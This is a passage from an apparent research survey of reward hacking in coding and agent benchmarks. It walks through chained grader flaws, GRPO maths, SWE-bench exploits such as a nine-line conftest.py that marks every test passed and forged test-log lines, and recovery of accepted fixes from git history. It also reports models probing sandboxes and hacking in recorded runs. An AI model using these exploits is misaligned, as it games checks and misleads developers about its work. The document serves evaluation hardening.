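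A model could receive the reward without intending to cheat, by passing all five visible tests and keeping an honest record of them under an unlucky file name. Experiments by EleutherAI, a research group, suggest that early exploits often look accidental. They fine-tuned a model on examples of coding exploits and measured how often it exploited other kinds of flaw. Near the start they found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, the same rate assumed here. At a later checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits followed reasoning without any word such as "cheat" or "bypass". Once exploits were common, this fell to 16.7% of 192. The model learned from examples rather than rewards, and the prompts contained hints about the flaws, so these rates may not apply to reinforcement learning.

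The chance of seeing the chain depends on the number of rollouts.

| Rollouts | Expected successes of the chain | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 15,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 500,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |

The first row follows from 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18. A developer who reads 1,000 rollouts therefore has an 18% chance of seeing even one example, and must then recognise an ordinary-looking log file as a problem. A training run with 500,000 rollouts in this environment would contain about 100 examples even if the model never learned from them. Half a million rollouts is not many by current standards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run that generated over 100 million in four weeks, though across many environments.

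EleutherAI point out that a training run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the hack is rare enough relative to the total number of attempts. Reading rollouts is an impractical way to show that a hack is that rare. To be 95% confident that it occurs less than once in 500,000 rollouts, a developer would have to examine about 1.5 million without finding one, three times as many as the training run contains.

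The calculation also assumes that the model has some chance of finding the hack, and that chance varies between models. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models arithmetic puzzles together with a test file that they could rewrite. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 worked examples, roughly 1.2% of which contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in 80 to 90% of attempts at their peak, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did. The rate of 0.0002 in the worked example would therefore apply to one model, and a developer would have to measure it again for the next.

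### What one success does to the model

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which divides each rollout's difference from the group's average reward by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation.

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight succeeds through the chain and the other seven fail. The average reward is 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) calculate advantages this way in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses a slightly different standard deviation, which would give the successful rollout an advantage of 2.47. Without division by the standard deviation,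 its advantage would be 0.875.

The division makes a rare success count for more. Each success has an advantage of 1 if half the group succeeds, but only 0.38 if seven of the eight do. An accidental hack therefore gets the strongest reinforcement on tasks that the model can't yet do. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes that the update on such tasks is noisy because it depends on the one or two rollouts that happened to succeed. In this example, the only success would be the rollout that put a log file in the wrong place.

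Soubki and colleagues simulate a simplified model in which each action has a score that determines its probability. An update changes each action's score by the step size times the total advantage of the rollouts that took it, divided by the size of the group. The hack's score therefore rises by 2.65 / 8 ≈ 0.33 times the step size. If the seven failures all took the same ordinary action, its score falls by the same amount. With a step size of 1, the update multiplies the odds of the hack relative to the ordinary action by e^0.66, or about 1.9. With a step size of 0.1, the odds rise by about 7%. The growth compounds at either step size, because a more probable hack also appears in more groups.

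Small experiments with real language models show similar growth. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of stories at first and in 47.7% after 100 training steps. Prime Intellect conclude that no hack is too rare to be exploited. However, 0.16% is eight times the rate in this section's example, and a rarer hack would take longer to appear for the first time.

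Another of their experiments supports the point about difficult tasks. The model received a hidden reward for using the word "silver" while trying to satisfy several writing rules. When it got credit only for satisfying every rule, which it almost never managed, "silver" took 38 steps to appear in half of its answers. With partial credit for the same rules, this took 58 steps.

But the initial rate doesn't determine how soon a hack takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 training runs on coding problems with planted loopholes. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the point where half of their rollouts were hacks. Generating more rollouts per problem could bring that point forward, probably because the model had more chances to discover the hack. Four problem orderings that they chose with a simulator delayed the takeover by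 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. So a developer can't infer from a rate of 0.0002 when the shared-folder hack would become common, or assume that another run with the same settings would repeat the timing.

### A first step that earns nothing

Saving a file in the results folder earns no reward by itself. Suppose that 30% of rollouts repair the bug whether or not they save a file there. Rollouts that save one then do no better than the others on average, and training has no systematic reason to make the habit more common than 2%. Soubki and colleagues express this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a behaviour that an observer can recognise from the rollout itself, it reduces to

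change in the behaviour's average level = Cov(w, s).

Here s measures the behaviour in a rollout, w is the factor by which the update multiplies that rollout's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. A behaviour the grader ignores becomes more common only if it tends to occur in rollouts that training makes more probable.

Partial progress along the chain doesn't help either. A rollout that saves a false summary with a spelling mistake earns 0, just like a rollout that saves nothing. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that a group with identical rewards gives no learning signal. Like someone breaking into a network, a model that sees the effects of its actions can tell within a rollout that one exploit has worked and continue from there, but it can't learn the chain one link at a time from the final reward. If a chain required two unrelated actions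 that each occurred in 1% of rollouts, both would occur together in about one rollout in 10,000.

When a whole chain succeeds, every step in it gets credit. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training several cooperating models, describes how a single reward at the end of a rollout becomes an advantage for all the outputs that contributed to it. In the example, the command that saves the log would receive the full advantage of 2.65, and so would any irrelevant commands in the same rollout.

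The first step can also become common earlier if something else rewards it. The report-writing tasks in this environment reward it, because a model must save a file in the results folder to complete them. If the habit carried over to bug repairs and rose from 2% to 40% of rollouts, and 1% of those still produced the accepted format, the chain would succeed once in 250 rollouts instead of once in 5,000. A developer who read 1,000 rollouts at that stage would have a 98% chance of seeing it succeed, but one who read 1,000 before training would probably have seen nothing. Honest work could also make the first step more common if the model tends to save logs in the same rollouts where it tests its repairs carefully.

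Soubki and colleagues observed this kind of side effect when they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When three quarters of the suggestions were right, two of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training if only a quarter were right, which is the rate expected from guessing among four options. The reward was accurate throughout, so a developer who checked only the grader would have had no reason to expect the model to follow wrong suggestions.

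### Would strict least privilege have been enough?

The principle of least privilege gives each program only the access it needs. To repair the bug, the model has to edit the project and run the visible tests, but it doesn't need the results folder. A reviewer who applied the principle to the whole family of tasks could still approve the access, since other tasks use that folder. The checklist by Wang and colleagues therefore recommends auditing permissions for each task instead of using one permissive default. Even the report-writing tasks need only a place to submit a report, which could be separate from the log.

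The other two links violate the principle less obviously. The harness needs permission to write its own log, and the parser needs permission to read it. Neither permission gives the model any additional access. The links are flaws because they involve unnecessary trust. The harness keeps whatever the file already contains, and the parser accepts any line with the right format. A reviewer could flag both by extending the principle from access to trust, but would probably see a reason to do so only after learning that the model can write to the file.

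A strict least-privilege review would therefore certainly have flagged one link, which would have been enough to break the chain. But the developers might grant an exception, because separate folders take some work to set up and maintain, and the reviewer has no example of harm to justify them. If the developers kept the shared folder, none of the other reviews would stop the chain.

Removing one link is enough here because every route to the unearned reward uses all three. Suppose the harness also copies everything the repaired code prints into the log. A model could then write a "repair" that prints a false summary during the hidden tests. This second chain combines the printed output with the lenient parser, so it works without access to the results folder. It also works if the harness deletes the old log first, because the false line appears afterwards.

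Separating the folders or deleting the old log would break only the original chain. A developer who made either repair and then retried the original exploit would see it fail and might conclude that the environment was safe. Making the parser reject logs with two summaries would break both chains, because both depend on the parser accepting the first match. Repairing more than one link may be worthwhile even in the simpler environment, because a strict parser would still prevent the hack if a developer later restored appending to investigate a crash.

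## Software-repair tasks: files and histories left within the model's reach

The bug-repair environment in the worked example is fictional, but many real coding environments use the same kind of task. Developers usually build them from public software projects, which supply real bugs and the repairs their maintainers accepted. The two main ways a model can cheat on such a task are to interfere with the tests and to find the accepted repair and submit it.

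### How a public repository becomes a repair task

A project's repository holds its code and its history, a series of saved versions called commits. Users report bugs in written descriptions called issues. A developer who fixes a bug submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the maintainers merge it into the project if they approve.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind the Qwen language models describe how they turn pull requests into training tasks automatically.

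1. Take a merged pull request that refers to an issue, and separate its changes into the fix and the new tests.
2. Return the repository to the base commit, the version just before the fix, and install the project in a container.
3. Write a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail.
4. Confirm that the script fails on the buggy code and passes once the fix is in place. If it doesn't, an agent revises the script.

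The model receives the issue and the code at the base commit. It edits the code, and the script's result becomes the reward. The script checks only the final state of the code, so the reward doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it.

### A configuration file that passes every test

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from the same kind of task. The evaluator receives the model's work as a patch, a list of changes to files. It applies the patch in a container, restores the test files that the project's developers changed along with their fix, and runs the tests. It then reads the results from the log the tests print.

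Many of the projects use PyTest, a testing framework for Python. PyTest automatically loads files named `conftest.py`, which projects use to prepare data and adjust how their tests run. Wang and colleagues describe a nine-line `conftest.py` that changes every test's result to "passed" by adding a function that PyTest calls after each test. The evaluator doesn't remove the file, because it restores only the files on its list. With this file as its entire patch, BenchJack passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, without repairing anything.

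The exploit depends on four properties, each with an ordinary justification.

| Property | Why it looks harmless | A change that would stop this exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A patch may add new files | Honest repairs sometimes need them | Refuse patches that add configuration files |
| The evaluator restores only listed files | The list covers the tests that came with the fix | Delete any configuration file that the original project lacked |
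| PyTest loads `conftest.py` automatically | Projects rely on it to set up their tests | Switch off automatic loading |
| The evaluator believes the log | Its own command produced the log | Get the results from a source that the model's code can't influence |

Any one of these changes would make the nine-line file useless, so the four properties pass the removal test. The first two are almost one property, because both allow the file to be present when the tests start. In different parts of their paper, Wang and colleagues classify the flaw as poor isolation, a gap in the evaluation logic, and trust in untrusted output. All three descriptions fit, and a developer could reasonably start the repair with any of them.

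### What the repairs removed

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmark and then attacked it again. The repaired evaluator rejected any patch that created or changed `conftest.py` or one of several similar files. It also ignored "passed" lines unless they named something that looked like a real test. The agent made these repairs together, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of each one. However, they credit the ban on configuration files with stopping the original exploit.

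BenchJack got around the ban with a patch that added a module with an unremarkable name to the project and one line that imported it. The module ran when the tests loaded the project. It found the expected tests in the evaluation script, printed a "passed" line for each, and ended the process before any real test could report a failure. This worked on 400 of the 500 tasks. Most of the other 100 came from Django, a web framework whose tests print their results in a different format.

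The second exploit requires the tests to run the model's code, which they must do to test it, and the evaluator to accept what that code prints. It also reads the test names from a script in the container, but it doesn't need a configuration file or automatic loading. Hiding the names would probably have stopped this version, but code running inside the test process could also change PyTest's results directly, without the names.

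The original exploit was therefore a chain, but it was only one route to the reward. The second exploit also added a file that the evaluator left in place, but it could have put the same code in an existing source file, which honest repairs have to change. The only one of the four links that both routes need is the evaluator's trust in a log that the model's code can write. The other three made the hack short and easy to reuse. Someone reviewing only the evaluator could have noticed the misplaced trust by asking who can write to the log, without knowing anything about `conftest.py`.

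The repairs to SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark with 731 tasks, show that this trust is hard to remove. The original exploit passed every task. For the Python projects, it used a `conftest.py` to overwrite the parser, the program in the container that reads the log. To repair the benchmark, the coding agent moved the parser out of the container, cut off network access, and deleted configuration files from the project's top folder before testing.

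PyTest also loads configuration files from subfolders, so BenchJack put one in a subfolder for two of the projects. For a third, it supplied a fake Python program that printed the expected results. The new exploits passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks (about 64%) and none of the 465 tasks in other languages. The model could no longer rewrite the parser, but the parser still read lines that the model's code had printed.

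Running the tests in a fresh container has a similar limit. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a protocol that copies only a cleaned source patch into a new sandbox, then adds the hidden tests. This excludes background programs, altered packages and edited tests from the rollout. But the patch still contains the model's code, and the SWE-bench exploit required only that code.

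### Later commits in a reset repository

The other way to cheat is to use the accepted fix, without changing the tests. Developers usually prepare a task by copying the project's full repository and resetting it to the base commit. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that this can leave the fix inside the sandbox.

Git, the program that manages these repositories, stores every commit as a separate object. Branches and tags are names that point to commits. A reset moves a name to an older commit but doesn't delete the newer ones. Git deletes those only in a later clean-up, and by default it keeps recent objects and any commit still listed in its record of where each name used to point. A model with a command line can read commits on other branches or search Git's storage for commits that no name points to. These commits may include the fix, with a message that describes the bug.

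Wang and colleagues cite an issue on the project page of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to the issue, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the accepted fixes. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. NIST reported in 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified had also found agents searching a project's history for its future state.

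This hack could be described as a chain of three properties: the repository contains later commits, the model has a command line, and the grader accepts a correct patch whatever its origin. Changing any of them would stop the hack. But the model needs a command line to run tests and examine the project, and a grader that receives only the patch can't distinguish one the model wrote from one it copied. The later commits are the only real flaw, and in an ordinary coding sandbox they are enough to make the hack possible. A reviewer could find them from the sandbox alone, by listing the commits made after the base commit.

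Deleting the entire history would be the simplest repair, but it can break honest work because some projects take their version number from Git when they build. *One to More, More to One* therefore keeps the tags on older commits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a similar compromise that keeps the history up to the base commit and removes everything after it.

### Copies of the finished code

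Removing the solution from a repository's history doesn't help if the finished code is somewhere else in the sandbox. While developing Maco-RL, Zhang and colleagues found models using a variety of such copies.

| Task | Where the model found the answer | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| A Django bug in SWE-bench | A later commit, which it opened with `git show` | Changed the function to match and checked the result |
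| A new feature in CodeWorld, their own training environment | `build/lib`, a folder that the build process had filled | Copied the code into the project |
| A new feature in FeatureBench, a public benchmark | A second source folder beside the project | Copied the code and repaired the errors when it was imported |

Models also recovered code from installation archives and a package manager's cache. Each flaw gave a separate route to the code, so Zhang and colleagues had to remove the revealing history, the build files, the installed copies and the extra source folders. They also protected the test files against tampering, a separate kind of hack.

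*MiMo-V2.6* explains that if developers build the project with the accepted fix in place while preparing the environment, the build can leave behind files that reveal the fix. Developers have to apply the fix at some point to confirm that the tests accept it, which is harmless if they throw the container away afterwards. Reusing a container without cleaning it is also harmless if it has only ever held the buggy code. The fix leaks when developers test it in a container and then give that container to the model without cleaning it. One person might approve the test procedure and another the packaging, each for good reasons.

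MiMo-V2.6's developers found many other routes that their cleaning procedures had missed, but only when they deliberately attacked the environments. A reviewer can search for later commits with a standard command, but has no equivalent way to list every place where a build system might have left a copy.

### What training does with a leak

In one early training run, Zhang and colleagues found that models exploited exposed code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Because the behaviour was more than three times as common among rewarded rollouts as among all rollouts, the Price equation predicts that training would make it more common.

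CodeWorld already checked each patch in an isolated environment, which protects the tests from whatever the model did in its own sandbox. This does not prevent the model from being rewarded for a copied answer, because the copied code passes the tests even when the grader is perfectly secure.

The Qwen team removed the most obvious leaks by deleting commits made after the pull request and disabling the network for tasks that didn't need it. They then ran an automated review of one model's rollouts and compared how often different behaviours led to a pass.

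| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix outside the environment | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The model still searched the history in about a fifth of its rollouts, but those rollouts passed slightly less often than average. It retrieved a copy of the solution much less often, and those rollouts had a pass rate 12 points above average. These comparisons are rough because a model may search more when a task is difficult, which would lower the pass rate even if searching helped. Training compares rollouts of the same task, so pass rates across all tasks don't show exactly which behaviour it would reinforce. They do suggest that cleaning the history removed most of the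 benefit of searching it, but that the model could still find the solution in other ways.

The team then compared reinforcement learning with and without a monitor. The monitor recorded each rollout's commands, file access and network use, and lowered the reward when it found a suspicious pattern, such as opening the original pull request. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of rollouts and added new shortcuts to the list of patterns.

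Across three versions of SWE-bench, the model trained without the monitor passed 68.8% of tasks on average. It passed 40.2% cleanly and 28.6% after using a shortcut. The model trained with the monitor passed 61.1%, nearly all of them cleanly. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the first model. Late in the unmonitored run, the share of clean passes fell sharply while the pass rate stayed high, so the drop was not visible in the training reward.

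The same monitor was used to train and measure the second model, so any shortcut missing from its list counted as honest work. The model may also have been able to solve some of the tasks it passed with a shortcut anyway. Even so, the difference is large, and it shows another way to deal with a leak. The monitor left the routes to the answer open but removed the reward for using them by checking how the model had obtained its patch, which the tests couldn't do.

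### Models that search after the answer is gone

Gui tested whether finished models look for leaked answers on tasks outside the public benchmarks. Gui chose 20 tasks that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Ten came from the Linux kernel, five from the video software FFmpeg and five from the compiler project LLVM. Nine models each attempted every task three times, for a total of 540 runs.

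The sandbox had no network access and no later commits, and Gui had purged the leftover objects from Git's storage. The models could read the project and propose a repair but couldn't change any files. Because they couldn't recover the answer from the repository, the study counts attempts to do so rather than successes.

Gui sorted the attempts into three levels. At the lowest level, a model looked for later commits on other branches or tried to download the fix. At the second, it searched Git's internal storage for commits that no branch or tag pointed to. At the highest, it searched the disk outside the repository for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probed the limits of the sandbox. Gui didn't count listing the full history with a routine command or recalling the fix from training data.

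At least one model made an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks. Gui gives no overall rate per run, but the per-task results differ widely between models. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, both MiniMax models made attempts on nine, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on six and Kimi K3 on four. Kimi K2.7 was flagged on one of those ten, and Claude Opus 4.8 on one of the full 20. In both cases the model had inspected installed packages while fixing a build problem, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

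Some of the other flagged behaviour may have been innocent too, since engineers often look at installed libraries. But the models' written reasoning sometimes left little doubt that they were looking for an existing fix. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was asked to fix a fault in a Linux network driver. It wrote that benchmark builders often copy a repository at the base commit and that the fix might still be present. It then checked the other branches, searched for leftover commits, tried to use the network, and looked for a second copy of the source code. When none of these produced the fix, it went back to planning a repair.

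Gui interprets this as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments that leaked answers. The Qwen results make that plausible, because the Qwen model used far more shortcuts after training without a monitor than after training with one. But Gui tested only finished models and couldn't compare them with earlier versions. A model could also have learned from ordinary text about Git that a reset leaves commits in the repository, and worked out the rest during the task.

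Whatever its origin, the habit makes a partial fix to the environment less effective. If developers delete one copy of an answer, a model that searches the branches, then Git's storage, then the whole disk will often find the second. Such a model also explores parts of the sandbox unrelated to the bug. Some models in Gui's study examined the network settings and the folder where a container may keep passwords, so a harmless-looking permission there could combine with other flaws in a way that no reviewer of repair tasks had considered.

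Developers can discourage models from searching for existing fixes by instructing them not to. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found widespread copying from Git history and from the projects' public code among three open-weight models on two software benchmarks. Telling the models to write original solutions greatly reduced the shortcuts and hardly affected their ability to solve the tasks. The paper still recommends strict isolation, because models given this instruction can still reach the answer.

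## Audits and planted flaws: how often a reward hack needs more than one weakness

Most hacks in software-repair tasks rely on a leaked answer or a log that the model's own code can write. Other kinds of task have different weak points, so estimating how often a hack needs several flaws requires a wider survey. The audit by Wang and colleagues also covers web browsing, desktop work, machine learning competitions and network management. Other researchers have planted flaws in environments to see whether models exploit them.

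### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier reports of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. The examples here come from their own audit.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The model and the grader share a container, a file system or a process | SkillsBench runs its tests in the container where the model has just worked |
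| Answers shipped with the test | The model can reach the reference solution | NetArena published 5,000 questions together with their answers |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text that the model supplies | AgentBench treats some submitted answers as Python code |
| Prompt injection | A language model grades the work and may follow instructions in it | WebArena puts the model's answer directly into the judge's prompt |
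| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any answer that contains the right string | On some WebArena tasks, a list of every number from 0 to 999 passes |
| Evaluation logic gap | The scoring code skips a check or passes work by default | Terminal-Bench counted a run without any test results as a pass |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes a file or log that the model could have written | FrontierSWE takes the score from a file in the model's sandbox |
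| Excessive permissions | The model has access that the task doesn't need | NetArena's containers run with full privileges on the host's network |

The checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions based on the classes. Six are about isolation, four about how the grader handles input, five about language-model judges, five about scoring, three about evaluation logic, and five about permissions. The remaining two call for adversarial testing.

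Some of these flaws are enough for a hack on their own. Wang and colleagues write that others, particularly excessive permissions, only "expand the hack surface" unless another flaw is present. Seven of the ten benchmarks lacked standard restrictions on the model's container, such as an account without root access or a closed network. The audit's summary table doesn't list excessive permissions as a major flaw in any of them, but the descriptions of individual exploits show that permissions contributed to at least three hacks that the table lists under other flaws.

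### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

BenchJack directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in this study) through three main stages.

1. Reconnaissance. The agent reads the benchmark's code to find the scoring functions, the environment in which models work, and every point where a model's output reaches the evaluator. It also lists all the tasks.
2. Flaw scan. The agent checks for each of the eight classes and records where it found a flaw, how severe it is and which tasks it affects. Conventional code scanners help by finding known patterns, such as functions that execute text.
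3. Exploit construction. The agent writes and runs an attack that aims for the highest possible score without solving any task.

The attack has to start the benchmark normally and leave the benchmark's code unchanged until the evaluation begins. It may use only information and actions that would be available to a model during a run. The second stage therefore resembles a review of individual components, and the third is a test of the whole environment.

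BenchJack found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks. On AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, the exploit passed 300 of 903 tasks. Wang and colleagues don't count how many of the 219 flaws are harmless alone, so the total gives little evidence about chains. They also acknowledge that a model might struggle to construct some of the exploits in an ordinary run.

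### Which exploits needed two flaws

The summary table lists two major flaw classes for four benchmarks and one for the other six. But listing two classes doesn't mean an exploit chains them, and applying the removal test to the exploits gives a different result.

| Benchmark | Major flaws in the summary table | What the exploit depended on |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Shipped answers, logic gap | An open network, public labels and a repeatable data split |
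| WebArena | Shipped answers, weak matching | Answer files on disk and a browser that opens local files |
| FrontierSWE | Isolation, trusted output | A shared sandbox and a trusted score file |
| SWE-bench Pro | Isolation, trusted output | A parser that the model's code can overwrite, and trust in its results |
| SWE-bench Verified | Trusted output | The four properties behind the `conftest.py` exploit |
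| SkillsBench | Isolation | A shared container and root access |
| Terminal-Bench | Isolation | A shared container and root access |
| OSWorld | Trusted output | A grader that executes text from the model's machine |
| NetArena | Code execution | A grader that executes the model's answer |
| AgentBench | Code execution | A grader that executes the model's answer |

MLE-bench consists of competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The benchmark's developers split public labeled data into a training set and a hidden test set. The model could read the splitting script in its container, and the script used a fixed random seed, so anyone could repeat the split. BenchJack downloaded the original data, ran the same split and submitted the true labels. Closing the network or choosing a secret seed would have stopped this exploit. The summary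 table also lists a logic gap, that the grader doesn't treat its own errors as failures, but the exploit didn't use it. The two flaws in the table are therefore separate, and the table omits network access, which is part of the real chain.

WebArena's two flaws also don't form a chain. The answer to each task was in a file on the same disk as the browser, which could open local files, so the exploit opened the file and submitted the answer. Moving the answers or blocking local addresses would have stopped it, but it didn't need weak string matching, because a correct answer also passes a strict matcher. WebArena's perfect hack rate probably overstates the problem, because some tasks use a language model as judge, and the program that stood in for the model being tested also answered the judge's questions. A real model could do that only if the benchmark used it as its own judge.

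In FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long coding tasks, the grader runs in the same sandbox the model has just used. One exploit saved a perfect score in the file that the harness reads and replaced the Python interpreter so that the grader wouldn't write a lower one. It relied on two flaws, the shared sandbox and the harness's trust in the file. Fixing either, by using a separate sandbox or computing the score elsewhere, would have prevented it. But the two are nearly the same mistake, since trusting the file is unsafe only because the model can write to it.

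The table lists only isolation failure for Terminal-Bench, but the exploit also needed root access. The test script used `curl`, a standard download program, to fetch the software that runs the tests. BenchJack replaced `curl` with a program that supplied a fake test runner, which reported a pass. Running the tests in a separate container would have stopped this. Limiting BenchJack to an ordinary account should have stopped it too, because such an account can't overwrite system programs. BenchJack had root access because most of the tasks' container files don't specify a user, and the default is root.

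The remaining three benchmarks each had a flaw that was enough for a reward hack on its own. OSWorld's grader, for example, read a desktop setting from the model's virtual machine and ran it as code. The other flaws that Wang and colleagues describe as chained with this one were alternative ways to hack the benchmark. One let a model pass 30 intentionally impossible tasks by declaring failure without trying.

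By this count, seven of the ten exploits needed at least two weaknesses together. The number depends on what counts as a separate weakness. It falls to four if FrontierSWE and the two SWE-bench benchmarks are each treated as having a single weakness, misplaced trust.

### Repairs and second audits

After a coding agent repaired each benchmark, BenchJack searched for a new exploit. The table shows the share of tasks each exploit passed.

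| Benchmark | Original exploit | New exploit after the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

Some repairs removed a flaw that only the original exploit needed. In MLE-bench, that exploit needed the fixed seed, the network and the public labels. After the coding agent replaced the fixed seed with a random one, BenchJack downloaded the public data again and matched most of the hidden test rows to it by ID number. This exploit still needed the network and the public labels, but not the seed. The repaired benchmark kept its network connection because some of the agents it tests have to contact the language model that controls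 them.

Terminal-Bench's repair put random markers around the test results so that a model couldn't forge them in advance, but it left the shared container and root access in place. BenchJack then replaced the shell, the program that runs the test script, and the replacement printed forged results between the genuine markers. SkillsBench's repair deleted suspicious files only below a certain size, so BenchJack padded its files with comments to get past that size.

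Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the data the grader reads came from a different account, process or container than the model's. If it didn't, the model could usually alter whatever the repair had added. This doesn't explain MLE-bench, where the repaired benchmark kept the private answers outside the container but the model could still get the same labels from the internet. FrontierSWE's result may be exaggerated because the real container images were unavailable, and on the substitutes several test scripts crashed before the new protections started. However, Wang and colleagues say the exploit also worked on tasks where the protections did run.

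Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks whose repairs had held up best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack couldn't find another exploit, although a stronger auditor might. The result is also weak evidence about the other six benchmarks, which they left out because those needed redesigning.

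### Chains in recorded runs

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examines reward hacks that models carried out in past runs, whereas BenchJack's exploits were built by an auditor. The researchers selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones on three benchmarks, and human reviewers labelled the selected runs. About 69% of these contained at least one reward hack. For each hack, the researchers recorded the sequence of weaknesses the model used.

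One example is a task in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The model submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that turned off the part of Lean that would have rejected it. The grader ran in its own isolated environment and rebuilt the project from scratch, but it applied the submitted setting and gave full reward. The hack needed both a submission that could include settings and a grader that applied them.

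In another task, the model had to match telecom records that referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format. The hack combined network access with public answers, this time in a recorded run. The grader couldn't distinguish the copied answer from honest work and gave it the same reward as another run that solved the task properly.

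The examples show that models can complete such combinations, but not how often they do so unprompted, because the collection includes hacks that researchers elicited as well as spontaneous ones. BenchShield also uses "chain" to mean an ordered sequence of weaknesses, whether or not it passes the removal test.

Zheng and colleagues also built a tool that traces how a model's influence or protected information could travel through an environment, before any model runs in it. It recovered 77 to 100% of the recorded chains in full, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23 to 94% for BenchJack on the same tasks and with the same underlying model. They tested their own tool on their own labels, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the result fits the idea that a reviewer finds combinations of flaws more easily by following connections between components than by checking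 for one class of flaw at a time.

### Long tasks and the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman measured how often 13 models hacked tasks that they could also solve honestly. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases. It has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, but its later training put less emphasis on reinforcement learning. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference in hacking rates.

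Hacking also became more common in longer series of tasks. The rate was low for one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task in each series, which is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see. The model can verify its own work on the earlier tasks. These series link tasks rather than flaws, so their length doesn't measure how many flaws a hack needed.

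The finding still matters for real chains because it concerns the model's incentives. Thaman made the honest work harder while leaving the exploits unchanged, and the hacking rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. Sonnet's increase alone could be chance, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be. A model that ignores a complicated exploit on an easy task may therefore use it on a harder one.

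### Planted flaws

Researchers who study existing environments have to judge afterwards whether a model hacked. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting known flaws and automatically recording when a model uses them. They tested 12 models on text games, such as Wordle, accompanied by a small file system.

| Planted flaw | What counts as a hack | Average rate |
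|---|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | Exploiting the bug | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | Reading it | 17.5% |
| A file with the solution | Reading it | 12.7% |
| A file whose text goes to the opponent | Writing to it | 3.8% |

In Wordle, for example, the bug padded short guesses with letters from the secret word, so a model could guess a single letter and learn the rest. Individual models' rates, averaged over the four flaws, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Each of these hacks needs only one planted flaw. The measure also counts access, which doesn't always bring reward. Models that read the solution won more often, but some of the bugs helped them little.

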